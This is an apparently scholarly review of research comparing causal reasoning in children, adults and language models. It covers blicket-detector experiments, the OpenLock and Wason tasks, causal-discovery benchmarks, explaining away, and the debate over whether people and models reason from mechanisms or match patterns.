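This works because a correlation between two variables doesn't show which one is the cause, whereas intervening on a variable changes only that variable and its effects. Removing gear A can change only what A affects, directly or through other parts, so if B stops, A was driving it, and if B keeps spinning, A was not.

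In an experiment that Schulz, Gopnik and Clark Glymour published in 2007, preschoolers inferred a toy's causal structure from the pattern of interventions and answered counterfactual questions about the toy. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2003 that adults could partly distinguish competing causal structures by observation alone, but did substantially better once they could intervene and watch the effects.

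Children also learn from other people's interventions. In *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, Goddu and Gopnik review a study in which 14-month-olds saw an adult touch a box with her head, which made it light up. The infants did the same, even a week later. But when a blanket had kept the adult from using her hands, the infants used their own. They had apparently learned what the action was for, not just its form. Most other animals learn much less this way, and even clever ones such as chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows have difficulty learning causes from events other than their own actions.

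### The blicket detector

Much of the research on children uses a machine called the blicket detector, which Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It lights up and plays music when certain objects, called "blickets", are on it. The word is invented and an object's appearance doesn't show whether it is a blicket, so nobody can solve the task from prior knowledge.

The first experiments showed that young children could make causal inferences about the machine. Gopnik says that by 2004 her group had shown that preschoolers could work out the direction of causal arrows, infer unseen causes and design new interventions.

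In later versions, the learner must also work out which rule the machine follows. Any one blicket turns it on under an "either" (disjunctive) rule, while a "both" (conjunctive) rule requires all of them at once. If the learner knows that exactly two of three objects, A, B and C, are blickets, there are three possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes six hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | A and B on the machine | A alone | B alone |
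|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | lights | lights | lights |
| A or C | lights | lights | dark |
| B or C | lights | dark | lights |
| A and B | lights | dark | dark |
| A and C | dark | dark | dark |
| B and C | dark | dark | dark |

Putting all three objects on the machine would be useless, because it would light up under every hypothesis. Suppose the learner starts with A and B, and the machine lights up. That eliminates the last two rows. Repeating the test or adding C would give no new information, because the machine would light up again. The informative test is A alone. If the machine stays dark, only "B or C" and "A and B" remain, and trying B alone decides between them.

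The second test is easy to skip. Someone who assumes an "either" rule may stop after seeing A and B light the machine and conclude that both are blickets. They would have correctly identified the blickets, but their assumption about the rule might be wrong.

In 2014, Lucas and colleagues found that preschoolers were better than adults at learning "both" rules. In this kind of experiment, as *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it, participants first see evidence about which rule the machine follows, then have to use what they learned to interpret ambiguous results with new objects. When the evidence pointed to a "both" rule, four-year-olds applied it to the new objects, while adults tended to fall back on "either".

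One explanation is that adults have stronger expectations. Suppose an adult thinks that "either" machines are nine times as common as "both" machines, and a child thinks that they are equally common. They then see evidence that is three times as probable under a "both" rule as under an "either" rule. The odds for "both" become 3 to 9 for the adult (a probability of 25%) and 3 to 1 for the child (75%). The adult's expectation may well be accurate for everyday machines, but it is a disadvantage in a laboratory where the experimenter has chosen an unusual one.

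### Language models prefer "either"

GX-Chen and colleagues turned the task into a text game. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. A model could put one object on the machine or take one off at each step, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects were blickets. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and several smaller ones. The researchers ran at least 16 games for each combination of model and prompt.

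The models did systematically worse with "both" rules, and worse with eight objects than with four. A simple program that always chose the most informative next step solved every game, so the tasks were solvable within the limit. The models explored much less efficiently than this program, and some at times did worse than choosing moves at random.

Poor exploration explained only some of the models' errors. When the researchers gave the models the program's complete record of tests, accuracy on "both" rules improved, but only DeepSeek R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse with "both" than with "either". The models also interpreted the ambiguous evidence like adults rather than four-year-olds. The researchers suggest that the models may have absorbed this bias from text that adults wrote.

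The researchers had the model list many different hypotheses, treat them all as equally likely and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the model did as well with "both" rules as with "either" rules. It could evidently represent "both" rules, but did not consider them readily enough by itself.

Some newer models no longer show the bias in the simple version of the task. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the rule and the blickets correctly every time, whichever of the two rules applied. However, the instructions named the two possible rules, which makes the "both" rule harder to overlook.

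Alderete's group also tested whether the model would notice a rule change that the instructions did not mention. In one test, A and B together worked the machine three times, and then the rule silently changed so that C alone worked it. The model gave the right answer in 79 of the 81 games in which it saw the machine operate after the change. In another 12 of the 110 games, it answered just before it could have noticed the change. A harder new rule, which required three objects together, lowered its accuracy to 80%, while a model with added software that watched for rule changes got every answer right. These results suggest that the unaided model could often revise the kinds of hypothesis it considered, although the group introduces the work by saying that current agents lack this capacity.

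### Adults and models on the same task

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared language models directly with people. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that neither people nor models would recognize the task. Each of four objects might or might not be a nexiom, and there were two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. Since each test had only two possible results, even an ideal experimenter would need about five tests to find the correct one.

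Of the 306 adults in the study, 102 did their own experiments, half with each rule. Six models played 24 games per rule. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right rule and exactly the right objects.

| | "Both" rule correct | "Either" rule correct | Average tests in successful "both" games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% | 10.9 |
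| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% | 12.0 |

Adults did far better with the "both" rule than earlier studies would suggest. Those studies showed people a fixed sequence of results, whereas adults in this one could choose their own tests and stop when they liked. They ran an average of 9.6 tests with the "both" rule and 6.4 with the "either" rule. Those who succeeded with the "both" rule averaged 11.2 tests, so those who failed must have averaged only about six, and many of them probably stopped too soon.

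GPT-5 was more accurate than the average adult under each rule and used slightly fewer tests. The other five models were less accurate than adults on the "both" rule, four of them by a wide margin. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally stayed below the top human performers, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have scored higher.

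Results from the remaining 204 adults help to show whether it matters who does the experiments. Each of 102 "observers" watched the complete record of another person's tests, so they had the same interventional data as that person but had not chosen the tests. With the "both" rule, 45% of observers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had done the tests themselves. Observers also identified the rule itself less often (69% compared with 82%).

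Acting helped even though it added nothing to the data. Someone who chooses a test usually does so to answer a question they already have, while an observer may be wondering about A when the other person is testing C. But with 16 possible sets of objects, 45% is far above chance, so people can learn causes from interventions they did not make or choose.

The other 102 adults proposed their own tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's tests. Only 12% identified the right objects under the "both" rule. The researchers conclude that planning tests doesn't help unless the learner sees their results. This condition may also have hurt learning, because learners would be misled if they took the result of a different test as the result of their own.

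### Taking what was learned to a new situation

A scientist who has worked out one mechanism can often investigate a similar one faster. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenLock, a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door. Three pairs of levers open it, and the player has 30 attempts to find all three.

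Each room has one of two causal structures. In a common-cause room, one lever unlocks three others, any of which opens the door. In a common-effect room, any of three levers unlocks a fourth, which opens the door. The levers' positions and colors change from room to room.

The human results come from a 2018 study of 80 players by Edmonds and colleagues. The table compares them with results from four models that received a text description of the room, with about 30 runs per structure. "CC" stands for common cause and "CE" for common effect.

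| | Found all three, CC | Found all three, CE | Average attempts, CC | Average attempts, CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 65% | 19.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 67% | 11.8 | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 87% | 16.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97% | 86% | 18.6 | 20.1 |

Every model did at least as well as people within a single room. Unlike people, some models did much better with one structure than with the other, and the easier structure differed between models. GPT-5.2 also did much worse when given pictures instead of text, finding all the solutions in only 39% of common-cause rooms and 10% of common-effect rooms. Gemini 3 Flash still solved every room from pictures alone.

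The second experiment tested transfer to a new room with the same structure. People needed 33% fewer attempts than without the earlier experience, and the benefit began with the first solution, which took 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. None of the models found the first solution significantly faster. Gemini's average for the second solution fell from 3.3 attempts to 1.1, and DeepSeek's from 7.5 to 5.6. GPT-5.2 showed no benefit.

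Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry an abstract causal structure into a new room, while models can use one only after they have found a solution there, and they call this difference qualitative. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because people had played the earlier game, whereas the models only read a list of its solutions. Practice with the controls could explain some of people's gain on the first solution.

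It also makes sense that knowing the structure helps most with the second solution. Before the first success, a player who knows that the room has a common cause still doesn't know which lever it is. Afterward, the player can keep the same first lever and try each of the other five second, and two of them will work. Gemini had little room to improve on the first solution, because even without information about another room it found one in 4.8 attempts, about as many as people needed with their earlier experience.

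### Tests that can only confirm

People often choose tests badly. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and get a yes each time. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake.

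Only six people got the rule right on their first guess, though 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their current hypothesis for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. The others' preference for tests that agreed with what they already believed is a form of confirmation bias.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 models a similar game with a variety of rules. Each model played 80 games with up to 45 tests. Success rates ranged from 6% for a small model that answered without written reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models mostly proposed sets that fitted their current guess, and those that did so less tended to succeed more often.

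The group then gave the models instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to pick a property of the last example and propose something opposite. Another was to look for two complementary rules at once. These instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% for the six models that reasoned before answering and had mixed effects on the other five.

Confirmation bias doesn't explain all the differences between models. Turning on written reasoning in one model, Qwen3-32B, raised its success from 33% to 41%, although it proposed far fewer sets that contradicted its hypothesis. A test that fits a hypothesis can also refute it if the true rule is narrower. For example, someone who suspects "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing even numbers" will discover the mistake by trying 1, 2, 3. The hidden rules in this study were mostly broad, as in Wason's, which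 favors tests that contradict the hypothesis.

Learning to run better tests on numbers also helped models discover causes. The researchers trained two Qwen models to imitate tests that the same models had proposed under the "opposites" instruction. Without any further instruction, the trained models then did better on a version of the blicket task, whose games they had never seen.

### Imitation and discovery

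Gopnik and her colleagues sharply distinguish passing on existing knowledge from discovering new causal structure. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary of a 2024 argument by Yiu and others, language models engage in "cultural transmission", which means they collect and pass on knowledge that people have produced. On this view, a language model may contain far more causal knowledge than a child but, like a library, can't find out how an unfamiliar machine works.

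The argument resembles the claim that language models are causal parrots, but it focuses more on where new knowledge comes from. Someone learned every causal fact in a library by intervening on something or making a good inference from observations. If machines only passed such facts on, the stock of causal knowledge would not grow.

This is a plausible description of what models do when they answer questions from memory, but the newer results suggest that they can do more. GPT-5 could not have learned from text which of four randomly chosen objects were nexioms, yet it found out in 46 of 48 games. It may have learned from text how to do a controlled test, but most adult scientists also learned that from other people and can still use it to make discoveries.

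A stronger version of the argument concerns which hypotheses a learner can invent. In most blicket experiments with models, the researchers supply the objects, the actions and often a choice of two rules. A child who picks up a new toy is given none of these and has to decide what might matter. Success at the nexiom task therefore shows that a model can discover which of several known possibilities is true, but not that it would have thought of those possibilities itself.

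### Learning from the results of actions

A common reply to Gopnik is that language models no longer learn only from text. Developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. A model that writes software can change a line of code, run the program and earn a reward if the program works, so it learns from its own interventions.

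Such data can correct a misleading correlation. If a system earned a reward whenever light Y came on in the panel with the hidden switch, it would find that setting X made no difference, but only if it tried X both on and off.

Goddu and Gopnik count reinforcement learning as a form of causal understanding, unlike learning by association. A dog that expects its owner when it hears a key in the door has learned a correlation, while a dog that barks to get the door opened has learned the effect of its own action. But Goddu and Gopnik call this understanding "first-personal", because it concerns only what the learner can bring about. Adults also understand causes that no one controls, such as the moon's pull on the tides.

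Knowledge gained from one's own actions can be very narrow. When experimenters tie a ribbon from the foot of a baby about three months old to a mobile, the baby soon learns to kick to make the mobile move. If they move the ribbon to the other foot, the baby has to learn the relation again. The reinforcement-learning agents that played OpenLock in 2018 similarly failed to transfer what they had learned to new rooms, despite extensive training. A language model trained by reinforcement learning starts with much broader knowledge from text, so it may not fail in the same way.

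Reinforcement learning also changes a model before anyone uses it, and might teach it to choose better experiments. When a finished model experiments on a blicket machine, its weights normally stay the same, and it infers the answer from the results in its context. To measure how much reinforcement learning helps, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training on tasks like these. The benchmarks below test finished models, so they show how well the newest ones can experiment but not which part of training gave them that ability.

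### How well the newest models choose experiments

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 6,727 simulated investigations. The variables have meaningless names, and the model must find the direct causes of an outcome, Y, and estimate how strong they are. It can use a limited budget to collect observations or run experiments that set some of the variables.

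The hard part is to distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. Suppose raising P by one unit raises Q by 2, and each unit of Q raises Y by 3. If the model raises P by one unit and lets Q respond, Y rises by 6, although P has no direct effect on Y. To discover that the effect is indirect, the model has to hold Q fixed while it changes P, and Y will then stay the same.

Many models never ran controlled experiments, in which the other variables are held fixed. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the full causal graph and only had to measure the effects, but it ran no controlled experiments in any of 15 attempts. It was much better at interpreting such experiments. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when given their results, compared with 9 of 15 when the other variables had been free to change. When effects were linear, the group attributed 94% of the errors it could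 classify to the choice of experiments rather than to the reasoning about their results.

Multiplying the model's budget by 125 raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more variables, but the model did not learn to experiment properly. Written instructions for a controlled comparison changed its behavior more. With these instructions, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per investigation and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without being told to, scored 100%.

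The benchmark also shows that experimenting is not always necessary. It has no hidden variables, so a model could find the direct effects from observations alone by statistically adjusting for the other variables. In 80% of the linear investigations in which a model had bought observations, it already had enough data to do this but never did. In the real world, hidden causes would often make this method unreliable.

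*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a more realistic problem. A production system, such as a greenhouse or a data center, has begun to perform badly, and the model must find the cause and recommend a repair using about 25 controls and 15 experiments. The controls have realistic names, but the benchmark assigns their roles at random, so the model can't rely on general knowledge about greenhouses. To pass, it must recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly correct explanation of the cause.

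GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. Yet Gemini had been among the best on a separate set of problems that specified the effect or decision to investigate. This suggests that deciding what to test is a different skill from answering a causal question.

The strongest models, the two GPT-6 models, tested a control that affected the cause, and moved it in the helpful direction, in almost 90% of cases. But they tried a working repair in only about half of cases, usually because their attempts were missing the right dose or a second control. Limited memory was part of the difficulty, since each model was given only its latest result and its own notes. Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56% when it was given the full history.

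A short program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working repair almost as often as Astra did, in 51% of cases against 53%. The program could not explain the cause well, so it would have passed far less often than Astra. Still, its repair rate shows that correlations are useful for deciding what to test, even when they can't establish what causes what.

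Some of the systems had a version of the "both" rule, in which two controls work mainly in combination. Changing one control at a time, the right method in *Causal Discovery Bench*, reveals little here because neither control does much alone. Astra repaired 61% of these systems and Sol 50%, but Opus only 3%. All three did badly when two independent causes each explained part of the problem and the repair had to address both. Astra repaired 6% of those systems, Opus 2% and Sol none.

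## Reasoning from mechanisms in people and in models

General knowledge of greenhouses did not help in the *ACED* benchmark, but a gardener with a real greenhouse would start from it. A gardener who knows that heaters dry the air and that dry air wilts plants would check the heater first, and might never need an experiment. The gardener has an idea of the mechanism, the process by which a cause produces its effect. Some researchers argue that people reason from mechanisms, while language models only match patterns in text.

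### How people look for the cause of an event

Traditional theories in psychology held that people identify causes by covariation, which means how often an event happens with and without each possible cause. Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (1995) tested this in *The role of covariation versus mechanism information in causal attribution* by asking people what they would want to know to explain an event. One event, described in *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017), was that John had an accident on Route 7 yesterday. A person interested in covariation would ask whether other people had accidents that night. Participants usually asked about possible mechanisms instead, such as whether John was drunk or whether the car had a mechanical problem.

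A mechanism might persuade people only because it implies a correlation. For example, if John doesn't know how to drive, he probably has more accidents than other people. A fourth experiment tested this by having one group rate how strong a correlation each mechanism implied. A second group received either the mechanism or a bare correlation of the same strength, such as that John is much more likely than others to have an accident. People blamed John much more readily when they were given the mechanism than when they were given only the correlation.

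Beliefs about mechanisms also affect how people interpret other evidence. In one study that Johnson and Ahn review, people learned that two events were correlated. This raised their belief that one caused the other more when they could see how it would do so, as with cut brake lines and a crash, than when they couldn't, as with a flat tire and a car that won't start. In another study, a ball rolled down a hidden ramp before the effect occurred. A delay normally makes people doubt that one event caused another, but here a longer delay made the causal link more convincing when people believed that the ramp was shallow and the ball slow.

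These results show what knowledge people use, but they don't show where people got it. Someone who asks whether John was drunk has probably heard that drunk drivers crash more often, which is a correlation. A language model trained on accident reports could easily ask the same question. So asking about mechanisms doesn't by itself show that people reason in a way that models can't.

### Does the mind build causal models?

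*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) contrasts learning as pattern recognition, in which a network gradually adjusts its connections to fit data, with learning as model building, in which a person builds an account of how the data came about. The person can then use this account to explain, predict and imagine, as well as to recognize.

In one of their examples, one character moves toward a box and another blocks the way. Even infants tend to interpret this as hindering. A simple rule that whoever blocks someone is bad would produce the same judgment. But if the box contains something harmful and the first character doesn't know it, the second is helping. If the first character knows and wants it anyway, the second is being paternalistic. The rule needs a new exception for each case, while a learner who represents the characters' goals and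 beliefs can work out every case from those.

The group also describes a program that learns handwritten characters by inferring how someone might have drawn them, stroke by stroke. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, it could recognize other examples of it as well as people could. By comparison, a standard dataset for training neural networks to recognize digits contains 6,000 examples of each digit. The program needed so little data partly because its designers built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. The comparison with neural networks is also less clear today, because a trained language model can learn some new things from very few examples. GPT-5, for instance, needed only about ten tests to work out which objects were nexioms.

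Davis and Marcus (2017), in *Causal generative models are just a start*, reply that human reasoning is richer than this account suggests. They argue that a model of the physical world can be a set of constraints rather than a step-by-step simulation of events, and that people infer many things about others without a detailed causal model.

For example, suppose someone puts a coin in a tin, closes the lid and carries the tin upstairs. To simulate this, a person would have to know the coin's shape and every movement of the tin. But anyone can tell without those details that the coin is still inside, because solid objects don't pass through closed lids. This constraint is knowledge about how the world works, so Davis and Marcus's objection to full causal models doesn't imply that people merely match patterns.

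### What people get wrong about mechanisms

People know much less about mechanisms than they think. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question about each mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

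Part of the fall in ratings may be a statistical effect. People whose first rating was, by chance, unusually high will tend to give a lower one the second time, whether or not they have explained anything. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises this point about a related finding, that most non-experts overestimate their abilities, and notes that researchers disagree about how much of that finding the effect explains. In Rozenblit and Keil's study, the effect would not obviously explain why people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of movie plots. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Most people know that pressing the handle flushes a toilet, but they may not notice that they don't know why the bowl empties until they try to explain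 it.

Lange and Kording observe that people will also wrongly attribute causes just to get a workable model of events. For example, suppose 1,000 people with headaches each try a different useless remedy. If half would have felt better within an hour anyway, about 500 will have a coincidental success to report. A plausible mechanism can make these reports more convincing even though the remedies don't work.

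### Explaining away

Psychologists often test causal reasoning with a pattern called explaining away, in which learning that one cause is present makes another less likely. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds whenever someone burns the toast or the battery is low, and never otherwise. Each cause is present on 30% of mornings, independently of the other. Out of 100 mornings, both causes are present on 9, only burned toast on 21, only a low battery on 21, and neither on 49. The alarm therefore sounds on 51 mornings, and someone has burned the toast on 30 of them.

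| What is known | Probability of burned toast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| The alarm sounded | 30/51 ≈ 0.59 |
| The alarm sounded and the battery is low | 9/30 = 0.30 |
| The alarm sounded and the battery is fine | 21/21 = 1 |

The alarm raises the probability that the toast burned. A low battery fully explains the alarm, so finding one returns that probability to 0.30. Without the alarm, the battery's condition provides no information about the toast.

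Someone who reasons only by association could get explaining away wrong, because burned toast and a low battery each go with the alarm and so may seem to go with each other. But getting it right doesn't prove causal knowledge. Explaining away involves only conditioning, and a generative model trained on enough mornings could reproduce it with any causal graph that fits the data. The test is more informative when a person or model receives a description of the causes but no frequencies, because the pattern must then come from the description or from more general knowledge.

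People's ideas about mechanisms can lead them both to correctly explain away one cause when they know of another and to make a basic error. In *Causal Attribution As Mechanism-Based Story Construction* (Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon, 1994), 62 students rated explanations for events such as a traffic accident on a scale of 1 to 7. They gave mechanisms such as poor eyesight an average rating of 4.25, but only 3.73 when they already knew of another mechanism, such as a slippery road. When the explanations mentioned only correlations, the average barely changed, from 4.08 to 4.17.

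Another group of students judged how probable each explanation was and gave two mechanisms together a higher rating (5.22) than one alone (4.80). This is an error, because two things can't both be true more often than one of them is. The researchers propose that people first recall a typical mechanism that fits the event, then build a story around it and judge how plausible the story is. A driver with poor eyesight on a slippery road makes a better story than either detail alone. But once poor eyesight explains the accident, the slippery road is no longer needed.

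### How people depart from a causal graph

In 2017 Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published an experiment in which 48 students learned about two causes of one effect. In one version, high urbanization and low interest in religion each caused high social mobility. The students learned no probabilities. They answered 11 questions on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how likely a society with high mobility was to have high urbanization.

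The students correctly judged the effect to be more likely when more causes were present. However, they explained away only weakly, and they judged one cause to be more likely when the other was present, even with no information about the effect. In the alarm example, the second error would be expecting burned toast because the battery is low. Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie had found the same kinds of errors in a 2014 review of research on how people reason about causal networks.

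Some apparent violations of independence are reasonable. Johnson and Ahn describe experiments by Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman on cases where one cause has two effects. If smoking causes both lung damage and financial trouble, then once we know someone smokes, learning about their finances shouldn't change our estimate of their lung damage. People mostly reason this way. But if the two effects are lung damage and blood vessel damage, people treat one as evidence for the other, even though they already know the person smokes.

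Participants may have a more detailed graph in mind, in which smoking damages cells and damaged cells harm both lungs and blood vessels. Suppose smoking damages the cells of half of all smokers, and this damage always causes both effects and is their only cause. Then half of smokers have lung damage, but all smokers with blood vessel damage have it. Participants who judge lung damage more likely in a smoker with blood vessel damage are therefore correct under their own graph, even though the judgment violates the researcher's.

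This explanation works less well for Rehder and Waldmann's students, because knowledge of real societies probably had little effect on their answers. Cities and secular attitudes may go together in real societies, which would make the two causes correlate. But the researchers varied the descriptions. For example, some students learned that low urbanization was the cause. These variations made no significant difference to the answers.

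### Language models on the same questions

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave the same 11 questions to four language models. GPT-3.5's answers often made no sense, but the other three models generally gave sensible ones. The table shows how each model did on independence and on the two parts of explaining away.

| | Keeps the causes independent | Lowers one cause when the other is present | Raises one cause when the other is absent |
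|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | Weakly | Weakly |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Weakly | Strongly |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | No | Strongly |
| GPT-3.5 | No, worse than people | No | Barely |

Three of the models were closer than people to the correct answer on independence, because they rated one cause at about 50 whether or not the other was present. No model did well on both parts of explaining away. Claude correctly raised its rating of one cause when the other was absent, but failed to lower it when the other was present.

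Since the descriptions included no probabilities, no question had a single correct number. The researchers looked for the causal model that best reproduced each participant's 11 answers, and measured how well it fitted. The correlation was about 0.77 for people and between 0.83 and 0.88 for the three better language models. Some of this gap may come from the answer format, because people used a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their answers toward the middle.

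The researchers also found that a psychological model of human error improved the fit for people but not for the three better language models. It assumes that a person first imagines a typical case, with everything present or everything absent, and then considers a few variations. A person who stops early has imagined mostly cases in which the causes occur together, so the causes seem correlated. The best fit was about four steps for people and 26 to 44 for the three language models, enough that the starting case had almost no effect.

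The language models did not treat one cause as stronger than the other more often than people did, so they probably were not relying on what they had read about economics, weather and society. An earlier version of the paper by Dettki and colleagues reported that the models used such knowledge more than people, and that Gemini failed to explain away. The published version reversed both findings, so results for individual models on this task may be fragile.

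### Newer models and unmentioned causes

Later models explain away much more strongly. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, measured how much the probability of one cause drops when the other is present rather than absent. In the alarm example, this drop is 0.70, from 1 to 0.30. The drop was 0.09 for people and larger for 24 of 30 model versions. OpenAI's o3 kept the causes completely independent.

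*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) then tested whether this depended on familiar words. The researchers replaced the variables' names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", so that a model could not answer by repeating familiar causal statements, and in some versions they added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost the same way in every version. Other models were less stable, though many improved when told to reason step by step. The researchers had no human answers for the altered versions, so it isn't known whether people would have done better.

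Most of the models also took the description more literally than people did. They treated the two stated causes as almost the only possible causes of the effect, while people seemed to allow for unmentioned ones. The instructions didn't specify whether other causes were possible.

Explaining away should be weaker when a reasoner allows for other causes. Suppose that burned toast and a low battery each set off the alarm half the time, and that something else, such as steam from the shower, sets it off on half of all mornings. When the alarm sounds, the probability of burned toast is 0.39 if the battery is fine and 0.33 if it is low. This drop of 0.06 is even smaller than the drop in people's answers.

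The students' beliefs were less extreme than that. According to the causal model that Dettki and Lake's group fitted to their answers, an average student thought the effect had a probability of about 23% with neither cause, 71% with one and 95% with both. Those figures imply a drop of about 0.18, roughly twice what the students showed. This estimate is rough because it combines averages over many people, but it suggests that allowing for other causes justifies only some of people's weak explaining away. Allowing for other causes also doesn't justify treating the two causes as correlated.

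### Do people and models both match patterns?

In these experiments, language models follow a stated causal graph more strictly than people do. This is nearly the opposite of the usual contrast, in which people reason from mechanisms and models match patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that people's everyday causal reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

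In one study, 142 people and 46 language models answered short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one question, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People were right 71% of the time overall. Two of the strongest models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%.

Details that should not matter changed people's answers. For example, 79% correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. People were also better at judging whether a city was still north of someone who had turned around than whether a painting was. Their accuracy across question types correlated strongly (0.89) with that of Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model.

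Lapses of attention do not fully explain these errors. When people in a second group answered repeated questions, those who had been wrong the first time had nearly four times the odds of being wrong again. Some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

However, some answers may reflect an assumption about the storyteller. People rarely mention a stove unless it matters, so a reader may reasonably suppose that the stew is being heated. Coffee doesn't usually go on a stove, which would explain the difference. People also did well when the question stated that the soup got colder and asked where it was, so they understood what stoves do. But this assumption can't explain all the answers, because people were twice as likely to think that knocking over a teapot would wet the table as to think so of a jar, although both questions made clear that the container was empty.

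Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of these errors in the models' attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another. They recorded a head's output on a slightly altered question and inserted it while the model answered the original. Some alterations replaced an irrelevant detail, such as changing the painting to a mountain, and others changed the relation that determined the answer, such as north to south. This let the researchers rank heads by whether the heads responded more to details or to the relation.

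Switching off the attention heads most sensitive to details quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Switching off those most sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same held on average across 15 models. The researchers conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, even though they also represent abstract relations.

This is good evidence that such heads affect how closely the models resemble people. However, the detail-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt all the later ones, and the researchers did not choose the random heads from the same layers. Switching off the detail-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so part of the lost resemblance may come from general damage. Nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person's brain, if there are any, so the claim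 that people use the same mechanism rests on people and models making the same mistakes, which different mechanisms can also produce.

The strongest models are the hardest case for the theory. They resembled people less because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models still match patterns, but with abstractions better suited to the task. The researchers could not check this in the proprietary models because they could not inspect their internals. If pattern matching can include abstractions that give the right answer regardless of the details, it is hard to say how it differs from using a causal model.

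The researchers accept that people can reason abstractly, since someone who misplaces the painting can usually see the mistake on reflection. But they argue that matching the whole situation to past experience suits everyday problems, where the details often matter. This agrees with much of the earlier research on mechanisms. People who ask whether a driver was drunk or a road was icy are asking about details, and they are using knowledge of particular situations rather than an abstract graph.

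### What standard should apply to models?

Agreement with people is a poor measure of how well a model reasons, because a model would lose points for avoiding human errors. GPT-5.2 would look worse than Gemma 4 12B on the questions about soup and paintings, although it got many more of them right. Comparisons with people are still useful for finding out how a model reasons.

Reasoning strictly from a stated causal graph is not always right either. A doctor who knows two common causes of fever and has ruled out one should not become certain of the other, because fever has other causes that nobody has mentioned. Dettki similarly warns that assuming few outside influences is not the best policy for every task.

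In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) distinguish between getting probabilities right and understanding structure, meaning which variables are related, in which direction and by what route. People often get probabilities wrong, for example when they estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Suppose 10 in 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of those test positive, along with 99 of the other 990. The chance is 8 in 107, or about 7%, but people tend to give much higher answers because they neglect how rare the disease is. They make this mistake less often when the problem explains that harmless cysts can cause a positive result. Researchers may therefore underestimate people's reasoning when a task gives no mechanism, and the same could be true of models.

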